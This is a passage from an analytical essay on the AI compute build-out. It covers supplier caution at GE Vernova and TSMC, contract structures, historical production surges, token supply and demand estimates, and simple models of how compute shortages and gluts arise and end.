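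By a rough calculation, paying twice as much for generation is worthwhile if it brings power forward by about four months or more. Chips make up about 65% of a data centre's cost and lose their value in about three years, so a year without power wastes about 22% of the total cost. Doubling the price of generation adds 7% to the total, which is as much as 0.32 years without power would waste (0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32).

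A single buyer can gain those four months by outbidding someone else for a place in the queue, but this doesn't speed up the industry as a whole, because the factories still make the same number of turbines. Higher prices help the whole industry only if suppliers respond by expanding.

### What turbine makers remember

Patel and Dean themselves give the main reason why money and urgency might not speed up the build-out. Factories for turbines and electrical equipment take decades to recover their costs, so at normal margins they are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Turbine makers have already expanded once for a boom that didn't last.

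In the late 1990s, independent power companies rushed to build gas plants. *Footnote to History*, an account of the turbine business in those years, says annual sales rose above 60 GW, compared with a peak of 9–10 GW in the mid-1980s. By 2001, developers planned to add 380 GW to a base of 750 GW. Schaal points out in *Why it happened?* that the industry normally grew by 2–3% a year.

The collapse was quick. In July 2002, GE announced about 2,500 job cuts, mostly in its turbine factories, and forecast that American orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more within two years (GE, 2002). GE had also just developed a new large turbine, and the head of its power business expected no return on it for at least five years (Modern Power Systems, *GE shows the H turbine to the world*).

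A second slump followed in 2017. GE shipped 102 turbines that year and expected to ship only 60 to 70 in 2018, and an analyst quoted in E&E News' *The wonder and woe of GE’s turbine business* (2018) blamed the company for misjudging demand. GE cut another 12,000 jobs and promised to shrink its factories, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018* (2018).

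GE Vernova, which now owns the business, was still cautious in October 2025. Utility Dive (2025) reported that its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for capacity beyond 20 GW a year. By July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) was planning for 24 GW in 2028, and it now aims for 30 GW in 2030. Strong demand raised planned capacity by half in little more than a year, but the extra turbines will take until 2030 to arrive. GE Vernova expected to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, well above the 12 GW implied by its shipments in the previous quarter. If it did, it needs to grow by only about 11% a year to meet its 2030 target.

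A lack of money doesn't explain the caution. GE Vernova said in a December 2025 release on Business Wire that it planned to spend about $10 billion on capex and research over four years and still have at least $22 billion left over. By October 2026 it expected $16–17 billion of free cash flow in 2026 alone, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) reports that the company had paid out $5.7 billion to shareholders in nine months and doubled its share buyback programme to $20 billion.

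A company that returns billions to its shareholders doesn't need its customers to pay for 20 years of capex. It would expand further if it were sure that a new factory would stay busy, or if prices were so high that a few years of sales would pay for the factory. Prices have not risen that high. According to MarketBeat, new gas contracts in December 2026 cost 10–20% more than a year earlier on a comparable basis. ServerNews reported a rise of almost 50% in the average price per kilowatt, but even that is only half the increase that Patel and Dean propose, so nobody has yet fully tested their proposal.

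### TSMC's caution

TSMC held back at a worse time. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush to buy AI chips, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024. It did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. A new fab takes three to five years, so the fabs TSMC didn't start in 2023 and 2024 would have been ready between 2026 and 2029. Stratechery calls the company a "de facto brake" on the build-out.

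When asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about it and that investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies and checking their finances.

On TSMC's July call (TSMC, 2026), Wei explained why he doesn't just add up what customers request. He believes each one tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three companies each honestly plan to win half of a market, their plans add up to 150% of it. The power developers of 2001 made much the same mistake. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It also checks the progress of data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

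Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC turned down requests for more chips from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps supply Google's chips. TSMC had already faced idle production lines and shrinking margins after the pandemic electronics boom, and an AI bust could leave customers unable to pay for their orders.

TSMC also holds its prices below what the market would bear. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but customers could not survive such a sudden increase. Much of the money in Patel and Dean's argument therefore stays with Nvidia instead of reaching TSMC, which decides how many fabs to build. TSMC is still very profitable, with a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

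Demand eventually overcame the caution. TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, and that banks forecast spending of $85–90 billion in 2027. However, capacity will grow more slowly than spending. Wei said that part of the July increase came from higher tool prices, and TSMC says 2 nm capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of 3 nm capacity.

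### Build now or wait?

A supplier can have good reason to wait even when expansion looks profitable. Suppose a new factory costs $10 billion. If AI demand lasts, the factory earns $20 billion over its life. If demand collapses before the factory opens, it earns only $2 billion, from other customers. The supplier considers the two outcomes equally likely.

Building now makes $10 billion if demand lasts and loses $8 billion if it collapses, for an average profit of $1 billion. The supplier could instead wait two years to see whether demand lasts. If it does, the supplier builds then, misses the most profitable years and earns $15 billion, for a profit of $5 billion. If demand has collapsed, the supplier doesn't build and loses nothing. Waiting makes an average profit of $2.5 billion, so the supplier waits. It would build now only if it thought demand had at least a 62% chance of lasting.

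Buyers can change this choice in several ways. The figures are the supplier's profit in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Demand lasts | Demand collapses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two years | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Build now, no contract | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Build now, buyers pay $4 billion more | 14 | −8 | 3 |
| Build now, $4 billion prepayment | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Build now, take-or-pay contract | 10 | −2 | 4 |
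| Build now, customer pays $8 billion for half the factory | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |

Patel and Dean's solution is to pay suppliers more. This raises a supplier's average return but does not reduce the possible $8 billion loss, so a supplier that could not survive that loss might still refuse.

Buyers who prepay $4 billion subtract it from later bills but lose it if they cancel. The prepayment has the same effect on the supplier's average as the higher price, but if demand lasts, it costs the buyers only the interest on their money.

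Under a take-or-pay contract, buyers pay for a minimum quantity whether or not they take it. In the example, this guarantees the factory at least $8 billion in income, but only if the buyer can still pay after demand collapses. If the buyer had a 50% chance of going bankrupt in the bad case, the supplier's average payoff would drop to $2.5 billion, no better than waiting.

With customer equity, a customer pays for part of a factory and owns a share of it. This speeds up expansion here because the customer pays $8 billion for half of a $10 billion factory. If the customer paid only $5 billion, the supplier's average profit would be $0.5 billion, and the supplier would still do better to wait.

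### Contracts signed in 2025 and 2026

GE Vernova's contract with SoftBank covers slightly less than 8 GW of equipment for a single site in Ohio. By December 2026, according to MarketBeat, GE Vernova had collected more than half of the contract's value in advance, although it doesn't expect shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029.

The company also signed contracts for 18 GW of turbines between October and early December 2025. It expects to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, with at least 90 GW in its order backlog and most of the rest as reservations for later delivery. At 30 GW a year, the whole amount would keep its factories busy for five years and the backlog alone for three. That is far longer than most manufacturers can foresee demand, but much shorter than the 10 to 30 years such factories normally take to pay for themselves.

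According to *Footnote to History*, turbine makers also demanded reservation agreements and non-refundable deposits in the boom of the late 1990s, and GE still had to cut thousands of jobs. Deposits compensate a supplier for cancelled orders, but not for a lack of new orders once the existing ones run out.

Chip designers have made longer commitments too. Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* reports that AMD is adding to the more than $10 billion it promised its Taiwanese supply chain in May, and now plans with its suppliers three to five years ahead instead of one or two. How much this encourages suppliers to expand depends on the terms, since they would bear most of the risk if AMD could withdraw its promise.

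Customers more rarely buy shares in a chip manufacturer. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, which gave money to a possible competitor of TSMC. The deal did not commit Nvidia to making its AI chips in Intel's fabs, and without such orders Intel would still bear the risk of a fab sitting empty.

### Delays that money can't shorten

Elon Musk, whose company xAI fitted out the Colossus data centre in 122 days, also wants to build fabs, in a project called TeraFab. Asked about it in April 2026, Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", SemiWiki reports. These steps must happen in sequence, because engineers can raise a production line's yield only after the line is built.

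Wei has an interest in discouraging a competitor, but TSMC's own schedule in Arizona supports his claim. By January 2026, the building for its second fab there was complete. TSMC had plenty of cash, customers were pressing for more American capacity, and it had already brought the schedule forward. It still expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027, about a year and a half later at the earliest.

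Moving to another chipmaker doesn't avoid the wait either. Wei estimates that a customer needs two to three years to design a chip for a new process and another one to two years to ramp up production.

With more money, a chipmaker can build more fabs at the same time. TSMC's 20 projects should eventually produce about four times as many new fabs as five would, but the first won't open any sooner. The projects also compete for the same tools and engineers, and the rising tool prices that Wei complained about suggest that this competition is already expensive.

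Some responses are faster because they need no new construction. TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. These measures let chip output respond a little within a year, but they depend on older lines that TSMC can convert only once.

### Three earlier surges

History offers examples of both very fast expansion and painful overexpansion. The table compares annual output or installation, not the total stock.

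| Surge | Start | Later level | Average growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, 1940–1944 | About 6,000 a year | About 96,000 a year | 2.0 |
| US gas power plants, 1994–1999 to 2000–2005 | Under 5.5 GW a year | About 33 GW a year | At least 1.35 |
| Solar panels installed worldwide, 2010–2024 | About 17 GW a year | About 600 GW a year | 1.3 |

The number of aircraft produced in America roughly tripled in 1941, grew 2.5-fold in 1942 and 1.8-fold in 1943, and then rose by only about a tenth in 1944. Planes became heavier, so these figures understate the later growth in output. The government bought nearly all the planes, paid for many of the factories and stopped the production of civilian cars in 1942. Carmakers could then use their workers, buildings and machine tools to make aircraft and engines.

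AI compute has recently grown almost as fast. Epoch AI puts yearly growth in new computing power at 2.5-fold, which is about 1.8-fold in gigawatts after allowing for more efficient chips. As in the war, much of the increase came from diverting existing capacity, in this case from making wafers for phones and laptops. Wartime growth is therefore a good comparison only while capacity is still being diverted.

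The gas boom involved no emergency powers. Developers added 196.5 GW of American gas plants between 2000 and 2005, more than six times the total for the previous six years, according to Power Magazine's *Generator Maintenance*. This is good evidence for Patel and Dean, because turbine makers and builders greatly expanded once the orders arrived. But in the following six years, additions fell to less than a quarter of that level. Anyone deciding whether to build a turbine factory today has to consider that drop as well as the boom.

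Solar power grew more slowly than wartime aircraft production but for much longer, with annual installations rising about 35-fold in 14 years. Panels are small, identical products. Many competing manufacturers, mostly in China, kept adding factories even when falling prices caused heavy losses, and others would have taken the place of any that hesitated.

Fabs lack this advantage, because nobody could replace TSMC or ASML for years if either waited. Wartime aircraft factories also trained large numbers of people with no experience, while the engineers who raise yields at a fab need years of practice. Wartime purchase guarantees would be much easier to copy, since governments or AI companies could promise to buy a fab's output before construction starts.

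Growth of about 30% a year, as in the gas boom and solar power, seems a more reasonable precedent for newly built chip capacity than wartime doubling. ASML already plans to raise EUV capacity by 30% in 2027. Data-centre buildings are more like solar panels, because builders can divide them into identical parts and order those parts from many factories.

### Could AI and robots build faster?

Patel and Dean compare today's data-centre construction to assembling a car in a driveway, because workers put together parts from many suppliers on site. They suggest that factories could instead build complete computing halls, with racks, cooling and power equipment already connected, and ship them to the site. This could save many months. However, someone would first have to build these factories, and would face the same risk as any other supplier if demand fell.

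Wei said in January that AI had helped improve productivity in TSMC's fabs, mentioning gains of 1% or 2%. These gains are valuable because they require no new machines, but so far they are small compared with the roughly 20% annual growth in advanced wafer output.

Much better AI could help most with the ramp-up, by finding the causes of defects sooner. Suppose a fab takes 30 months to build and 18 months to ramp up. Halving the ramp-up would cut the total from 48 months to 39, or by about a fifth. Even halving it may be optimistic, because engineers must wait for test wafers to pass through thousands of steps before they know whether a change worked. If robots also halved the construction time, the total would fall to 24 months, and industry could respond to demand twice as fast.

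Making large numbers of construction robots would take factories, motors and AI chips, so robot production would have a ramp limit too. If enough robots were ready to start work on a fab at the beginning of 2028, and everything went as well as in this example, the fab would reach full production at the beginning of 2030.

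## What happens in a scenario where a compute shortage is averted?

If industry expands early enough to avert a compute shortage, AI companies get more compute in the years when demand would otherwise have exceeded supply. Capacity still grows gradually, and a glut can follow as easily as after a shortage. It is too late to avert the 2026 shortage, since chipmakers said throughout the year that they couldn't fill their orders. That shortage can now end only if supply catches up or demand slows.

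### Supply and demand in tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) measures the gap between compute supply and demand in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Its supply estimate assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, 3.4 million by the end of 2025, run one open model, Kimi K2.6, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

A chip answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by its computing power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed limited by how fast memory can deliver data. A server can read one group's prompts while it writes another group's answers, so the total time is the computing time or the data-movement time, whichever is longer. Serving more users at once is more efficient because the server loads the model from memory once for all of them. With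 short prompts, this helps up to about 870 users on a rack of 72 chips. Beyond that, the chips are computing all the time, and adding users only makes the service slower for everyone.

Epoch AI then compared its formulas with 111 test runs on real hardware. The best fit had chips reaching about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. After this correction, the world's supply depends mostly on how long the prompts are:

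| Prompt length (tokens) | Typical use | Output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent tasks | 0.5 billion |

The estimate of demand, 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second, is based on use by programmers, the heaviest users. About 14 million of them use AI every day. The low figure assumes that each uses as many tokens as the average Meta employee, and the high figure assumes that each spends $300 a day, reportedly the limit for some engineers at Apple. The high figure is hard to believe for demand today, because it would cost over $1 trillion a year, even counting only working days.

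Actual use was probably nearer the low end. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, about 0.6 billion of those are output tokens, which the chips could easily supply unless most prompts were very long.

The growth rates are more worrying. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed has grown about 10-fold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If these rates continued, demand would rise 2.9-fold a year relative to supply. The highest supply estimate and the lowest demand estimate give a hundredfold surplus, which would disappear in a little over four years. The lowest supply estimate and the highest demand estimate give an eightfold shortage today. The estimate is therefore a good reason to expect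 a shortage if the trends continue, but it gives little indication of when the shortage would start.

The supply and demand figures are also incomplete. The chips in the calculation provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so supply could be higher. It could also be lower, because AI companies need some of those chips for training. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that generate today's tokens. Token prices fell while use grew, so some of the 10-fold growth must be a response to lower prices. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, but still thinks that demand at a fixed price and model size is probably growing faster than supply.

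### Sold-out suppliers and falling rents

Suppliers agree that demand exceeds supply. In June, TSMC's C.C. Wei told reporters that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He expected supply to lag for several years, even with the new fabs in Arizona (Financial Express, *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*).

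By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company still found that demand exceeded supply after accounting for its customers' finances and the power their data centres need. TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, also said that demand exceeded supply (IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*). AMD said the same, and Micron had already sold more than 75% of its output for the 2027 financial year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

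All of these companies sell hardware and benefit when investors believe in a shortage, so their contracts are better evidence than their statements. Nvidia raised its commitments to buy from suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mostly to secure memory for several years, and it would lose a lot of money if it were wrong about demand.

Yet the price of renting AI chips began to fall in the same month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises that article, cites an executive at one AI service provider who said that multi-year rents for some advanced Nvidia chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

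SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also rents out AI chips from its data centres in Memphis. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The AI company Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, though neither company has confirmed this. A week earlier, Musk had said that Anthropic might want another 10 GW, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

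The fall in rents looks smaller over a longer period. Parekh's figures show rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, down about 9% since early November but still up 48% since late August. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX only brought small customers' prices closer to what large ones already paid (CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026)). United Daily News' *周末鬼故事多一則？* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the main rental indices have stayed fairly stable, so the chips may be held by the wrong companies. But those indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies rather than the giants that dominate demand.

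Order books can be full while servers go unsold, because TSMC is filling orders for chips that will run in 2027 and later, and the rental market covers chips that already exist, including old ones. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which should leave more for everyone else. Most likely, new chips are still scarce but the rush to rent at almost any price has passed.

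### A shortage averted and one relieved later

If capacity falls behind demand and then catches up, the shortage has been relieved, not averted. Both cases end with enough compute, so a forecast for the final year alone doesn't show whether a shortage occurs first.

Suppose demand and capacity both start at 100. Demand grows by 60% a year for four years and then by 15% a year. Capacity can grow by at most 40% a year, and once it catches up with demand, builders add only what they need to keep up. The numbers are illustrative, and demand means what buyers would use at the starting price.

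| Year | Demand | Capacity, starting on time | Demand divided by capacity | Capacity, starting 1.6 years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 171 |
| 1 | 160 | 140 | 1.14 | 239 |
| 2 | 256 | 196 | 1.31 | 334 |
| 3 | 410 | 274 | 1.49 | 468 |
| 4 | 655 | 384 | 1.71 | 655 |
| 5 | 754 | 538 | 1.40 | 754 |
| 6 | 867 | 753 | 1.15 | 867 |
| 7 | 997 | 997 | 1.00 | 997 |

When expansion starts in year 0, demand grows faster than capacity until year 4, when the gap peaks at 1.7 times capacity. Demand then slows, but capacity doesn't catch up until late in year 7. Based on the sum of the year-end figures, buyers go without about a quarter of the compute they want over the first six years.

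The last column uses the same 40% limit but starts the expansion about 1.6 years earlier. Capacity now meets demand exactly in year 4, and no shortage occurs. The required head start is the time it takes to grow from 384 to 655 at 40% a year:

ln(655 / 384) / ln 1.4 ≈ 1.6 years

A head start can therefore replace a faster ramp. Without one, builders would have to expand by 60% a year to keep up.

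Starting early is expensive, because someone has to pay for capacity that nobody needs yet. In year 0, the early builders have 71% more capacity than buyers want. Holding this surplus as chips would be wasteful, because chips lose most of their value in about three years. Fabs, power plants and grid connections last much longer and take longer to build, so it makes more sense to start those early and order the chips later. Nvidia's purchase commitments similarly give memory manufacturers a reason to build capacity before the chips that need the memory exist.

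The builders also have to guess how long the boom will last. Each additional year of 60% growth in demand adds about 0.4 years to the head start they need. If they prepare for two years of that growth and it lasts four, they will have started about 0.8 years too late.

Compute still grows gradually when builders avert the shortage. Capacity takes 5.6 years to grow from 100 to 655, with or without the head start. In year 4, AI companies have 1.7 times as much compute as in the shortage scenario, but they are never more than 1.6 years ahead of it, and the advantage disappears by year 7. A forecaster who assumes that the shortage is averted should therefore assume that compute arrives a year or two earlier, but keep the ramp limit in the model.

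### From shortage to glut

Builders can't stop the moment demand slows. If new capacity takes two years to arrive, the capacity that opens in years 5 and 6 is what they ordered in years 3 and 4, when demand was still growing by 60% a year. Suppose that capacity starts early, meets demand in year 4 and then keeps growing by 40% for two more years. It reaches 1,285 in year 6, while demand is only 867:

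(1.40 / 1.15)² ≈ 1.48

Capacity is then 48% above demand. If builders stopped, demand would take another 2.8 years to use the surplus. A shortage also leads to a 48% surplus if builders keep expanding for two years after they catch up in year 7. Because building takes time, capacity arrives late when demand speeds up and keeps arriving after demand slows.

A sharper slowdown makes the glut larger. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* includes an "AI winter" scenario in which investment growth crashes around 2029 and later settles at 5% a year. If demand growth in the simulation slowed to 5% a year instead of 15%, the surplus after two years would be 78%, and demand would take almost 12 years to catch up with supply. Old chips would wear out or become obsolete before then. If 30% of the chips went out of use each year, as in Epoch AI's GATE model, even this surplus would last only about a year and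 a half. Surplus fabs and turbine factories would last much longer, which is one reason their owners hesitate to build them.

Even if builders react perfectly, a slowdown in demand growth can sharply cut orders for suppliers such as chipmakers. With the early start, the industry adds 187 units of capacity in year 4 but needs to add only 98 in year 5. Orders for new compute fall by almost half, even though demand for compute is still rising by 15%.

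OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of a similar danger at an event on 16 November. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reports his concern that many suppliers are planning around the same few buyers. According to Fakti.bg, he said several chipmakers each expect OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others to buy huge volumes, although there is a limit to how fast these companies can open new data centres. Altman is one of those buyers and would benefit from cheaper chips, but Wei described the same danger when he said that his customers' honest plans add up to more than the market.

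Requests for electricity show the same double counting. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that large users have asked American utilities for nine times as much power as the firm expects new data centres to need by 2030. Contracted and high-confidence projects alone total twice the forecast. After one Ohio utility introduced special charges for large users, requests to it fell from 30 GW to under 6 GW.

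Companies have already committed to much of the capacity that will open in the next two years. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way and has added another 3 nm fab, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Parekh cites a June JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If demand slows in 2027, most of these chips and fabs will probably still arrive.

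Demand could slow because buyers run out of money, even if people want more AI. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that capital and politics have replaced equipment and energy as the main obstacles. The chief executive of Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said some sources of funding were "temporarily closed". Kress said that many such companies and AI developers were growing faster than their finances could support. The American midterm elections confirmed polls showing that many voters in both parties don't want data centres built near them. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), a market analyst says AI companies might also slow development because of AI's dangers, which would quickly affect chipmakers.

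A third way to end the gap would be for demand growth to slow sooner, without a faster ramp or an earlier start. If demand in the simulation stopped growing at 60% after two years instead of four, it would peak at only 1.3 times capacity, and the shortage would end in year 3.4 instead of year 6.7. Buyers would get what they were willing to pay for, but the world would have far less compute than if supply had grown to meet the original demand.

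### How much depends on the ramp limit

The results depend heavily on the choice of 40%. The table holds demand constant and varies only the maximum growth rate of capacity. The last column gives the surplus if builders keep expanding at that rate for two years after they should have slowed down.

| Ramp limit | Peak demand divided by capacity | Shortage ends | Head start needed to avert it | Surplus after a two-year delay |
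|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 3.2 | Year 31 | 6.3 years | 9% |
| 30% a year | 2.3 | Year 10.8 | 3.2 years | 28% |
| 40% a year | 1.7 | Year 6.7 | 1.6 years | 48% |
| 50% a year | 1.3 | Year 5.0 | 0.6 years | 70% |
| 60% a year | 1.0 | No shortage | None | 94% |

Raising capacity growth from 30% to 40% a year cuts the shortage by about four years, and a further rise to 50% cuts it by less than two more. The growth rate matters most at the bottom of the range, because capacity that grows by 20% a year gains very slowly on demand that still grows by 15%.

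The shortage would not really last 31 years, because buyers would change their plans long before then. But 20% is a realistic growth rate for part of the supply chain, since output of advanced wafers has grown at roughly that rate. According to 박, TSMC says its total capacity, including older processes, has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. AI compute grew faster than either rate by using wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops. A modeller who expects that source to run out should use a high ramp limit for the first year or two and a lower one afterwards.

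An industry that can expand by 60% a year never falls behind demand, but a two-year delay leaves it with almost twice the capacity it needs, as the last column shows. The industries best at preventing shortages can also produce the largest gluts, unless their lead times are short. Data-centre builders, who can finish a site in one to two years, can correct a mistake much sooner than chipmakers.

### Planning for 30% and wanting 40%

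Industry can also fall short without hitting any physical limit, because companies planned for too little. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives an example. Because of the two-year build time for large sites, companies must decide in 2028 what they want to open in 2030. Suppose they plan for capex to grow by 30% a year for five years and then find that they want 40%, which would bring it to $2 trillion in 2030. At the prices Patel and Dean expect, $2 trillion buys about 66 GW. The plan delivers much less:

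66 GW × (1.30 / 1.40)⁵ ≈ 46 GW

That leaves a gap of 20 GW in 2030, counting only the capacity companies add that year. Additions fall short in the earlier years too. If the cost per gigawatt stayed constant, the total shortfall in additions from 2026 to 2030 would be about 44 GW.

A forecasting error of ten percentage points removes almost a third of the new capacity after five years. Companies that notice the error in early 2028 can still order the missing 20 GW for 2030, but if they notice it in 2029, new sites won't open until 2031 unless they find a shortcut, such as the existing building that xAI converted for Colossus. Patel and Dean write that cloud companies and AI developers have wanted more compute than they had planned for in each of the last few years, so this kind of error is common. By late 2026, some companies seem to have made the opposite error and planned for too much compute.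 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see AI start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to.

### Closing a gap without new capacity

In year 4 of the simulation, buyers want 655 units of compute but only 384 exist, so demand has to fall or the available compute has to be used more efficiently.

A higher price does this by driving away the buyers who value compute least. How far the price must rise depends on how strongly they respond. If e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%, the price has to rise by a factor of

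(655 / 384)^(1/e)

With a demand elasticity of 2, the price rises by 31%; with 1, it rises by 71%; and with 0.5, it almost triples. The higher price ends the shortage in the strict sense that demand equals capacity, but it hasn't averted anything, because AI companies still have only 384 units. The 48% rise in B200 rents since late August may have worked this way, which could help explain why some renters later had chips to spare.

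Suppliers can also keep prices down and ration, as TSMC does when it charges less than customers would pay and decides who gets its wafers. Long contracts have a similar effect. They give AI companies first access to memory, while buyers of phones and PCs pay more for what is left, according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Calls RAM In Home PCs 'Terrible' Amid Global Memory Shortage* (2026). The newsletter Second Order by TKN reports in *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028. A new customer may find no capacity at any reasonable price while existing customers still pay the old rate.

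Some rationing gets more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Suppose users want 150 units during the day and 50 at night, and capacity is 100. A third of the daytime demand goes unmet, and half the chips sit idle at night. If users move 50 units of work to the night, the same chips can do all of it. This helps with tasks that can wait, such as a long coding job, but not with a live conversation.

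Altman makes a related argument that memory in a home computer might be in use only 5% of the time, while a data centre could keep it much busier. At 60% use, the same memory would do twelve times as much work. Altman has a commercial interest in this argument, since OpenAI sells AI that runs in data centres, but the arithmetic is right if home users leave their machines idle that much.

Smaller models can free up even more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit margin, so the real difference in running cost is perhaps fourfold. If users in year 4 moved about 55% of their work to a model that needs a quarter of the compute, the 384 units would be enough for everyone. Those users would temporarily give up some quality. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6 close to the level OpenAI's best model had reached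 the previous August, and expects future small models to match today's best ones quickly. Companies could keep the largest models for the work that benefits most, such as programming.

Cheaper AI also attracts more use, which can cancel the saving. Kress said that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May and that this had increased demand for computing. United Daily News, again citing TechCrunch, reports that total spending on AI has stalled, partly because use has not risen enough to offset lower prices. Both claims can be true, because if prices fall by 60% and spending stays flat, people use 2.5 times as many tokens. Whether that requires more chips depends on why the price fell. If models became 2.5 times as efficient, the existing chips could handle all the extra use. If sellers only cut their margins, serving those tokens would take 2.5 times as much computing.

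### Published scenarios without a shortage

BCG Henderson Institute built an early model with no shortage. The model combined moderate supply growth with what the institute considered bullish demand growth, and projected that generative AI would use only about 34% of the world's data-centre AI compute by 2028. The institute concluded that AI demand alone would not outpace the industry's ability to make the hardware, although energy might still be a problem. The forecast has held up poorly, as TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers all report, two years before its end date, that they can't make enough to meet demand. Demand assumptions that look bullish can prove far too low within two years, and a model that underestimates demand can show no shortage even if its ramp limit is accurate.

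McKinsey's *Powering AI* describes three scenarios for American data centres up to 2035. In "accelerated momentum", companies adopt AI faster than expected and the industry avoids supply-chain shortages. In "continued momentum", bottlenecks are moderate, and in "constrained growth", supply limits, regulation and public opposition slow the build-out.

McKinsey's first scenario assumes that there are no shortages. McKinsey doesn't set a ramp limit for chips or turbines and test whether supply keeps up. Up to 2030, it bases growth on announced projects, places in grid queues and companies' spending plans, which gives about 27% a year, to 121 GW of computing equipment. McKinsey considers this path fairly certain in all three scenarios. Avoiding shortages makes little difference before 2030, because the projects that will open by then already reflect today's bottlenecks. The scenarios diverge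 after 2030, when growth slows in all of them. In the continued momentum scenario, demand reaches seven times its starting level by 2035, which implies growth of roughly 16% a year after 2030.

A shortage of power could still prevent the favourable scenario. McKinsey counts about 40 GW of spare American generating capacity and 100 GW of committed new plants, but expects 50–75 GW of old plants to close by 2030. That leaves 65–90 GW to meet about 120 GW of new demand, a gap of 30–55 GW. This calculation uses the continued momentum scenario, so faster adoption would need at least as much power. McKinsey expects on-site generation to fill part of the gap. In its survey of power-industry leaders, 65% expected some on-site generation, mostly fuelled by gas. The companies that install it will have to join the queue for turbines.

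## What do published forecasts assume about the growth of AI compute?

Published forecasts of the world's AI compute in 2030 range from roughly 150 to 435 GW, although they don't all count the same equipment. They differ mainly on how long compute can keep growing at its recent pace. Some forecasters estimate how fast each link in the supply chain can expand. Others project spending and then check whether suppliers could keep up. In Epoch AI's GATE model, faster expansion costs more.

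### AI 2027: packaging and memory set the pace

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI overtakes human researchers by the end of 2027. Its compute figures come from a supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

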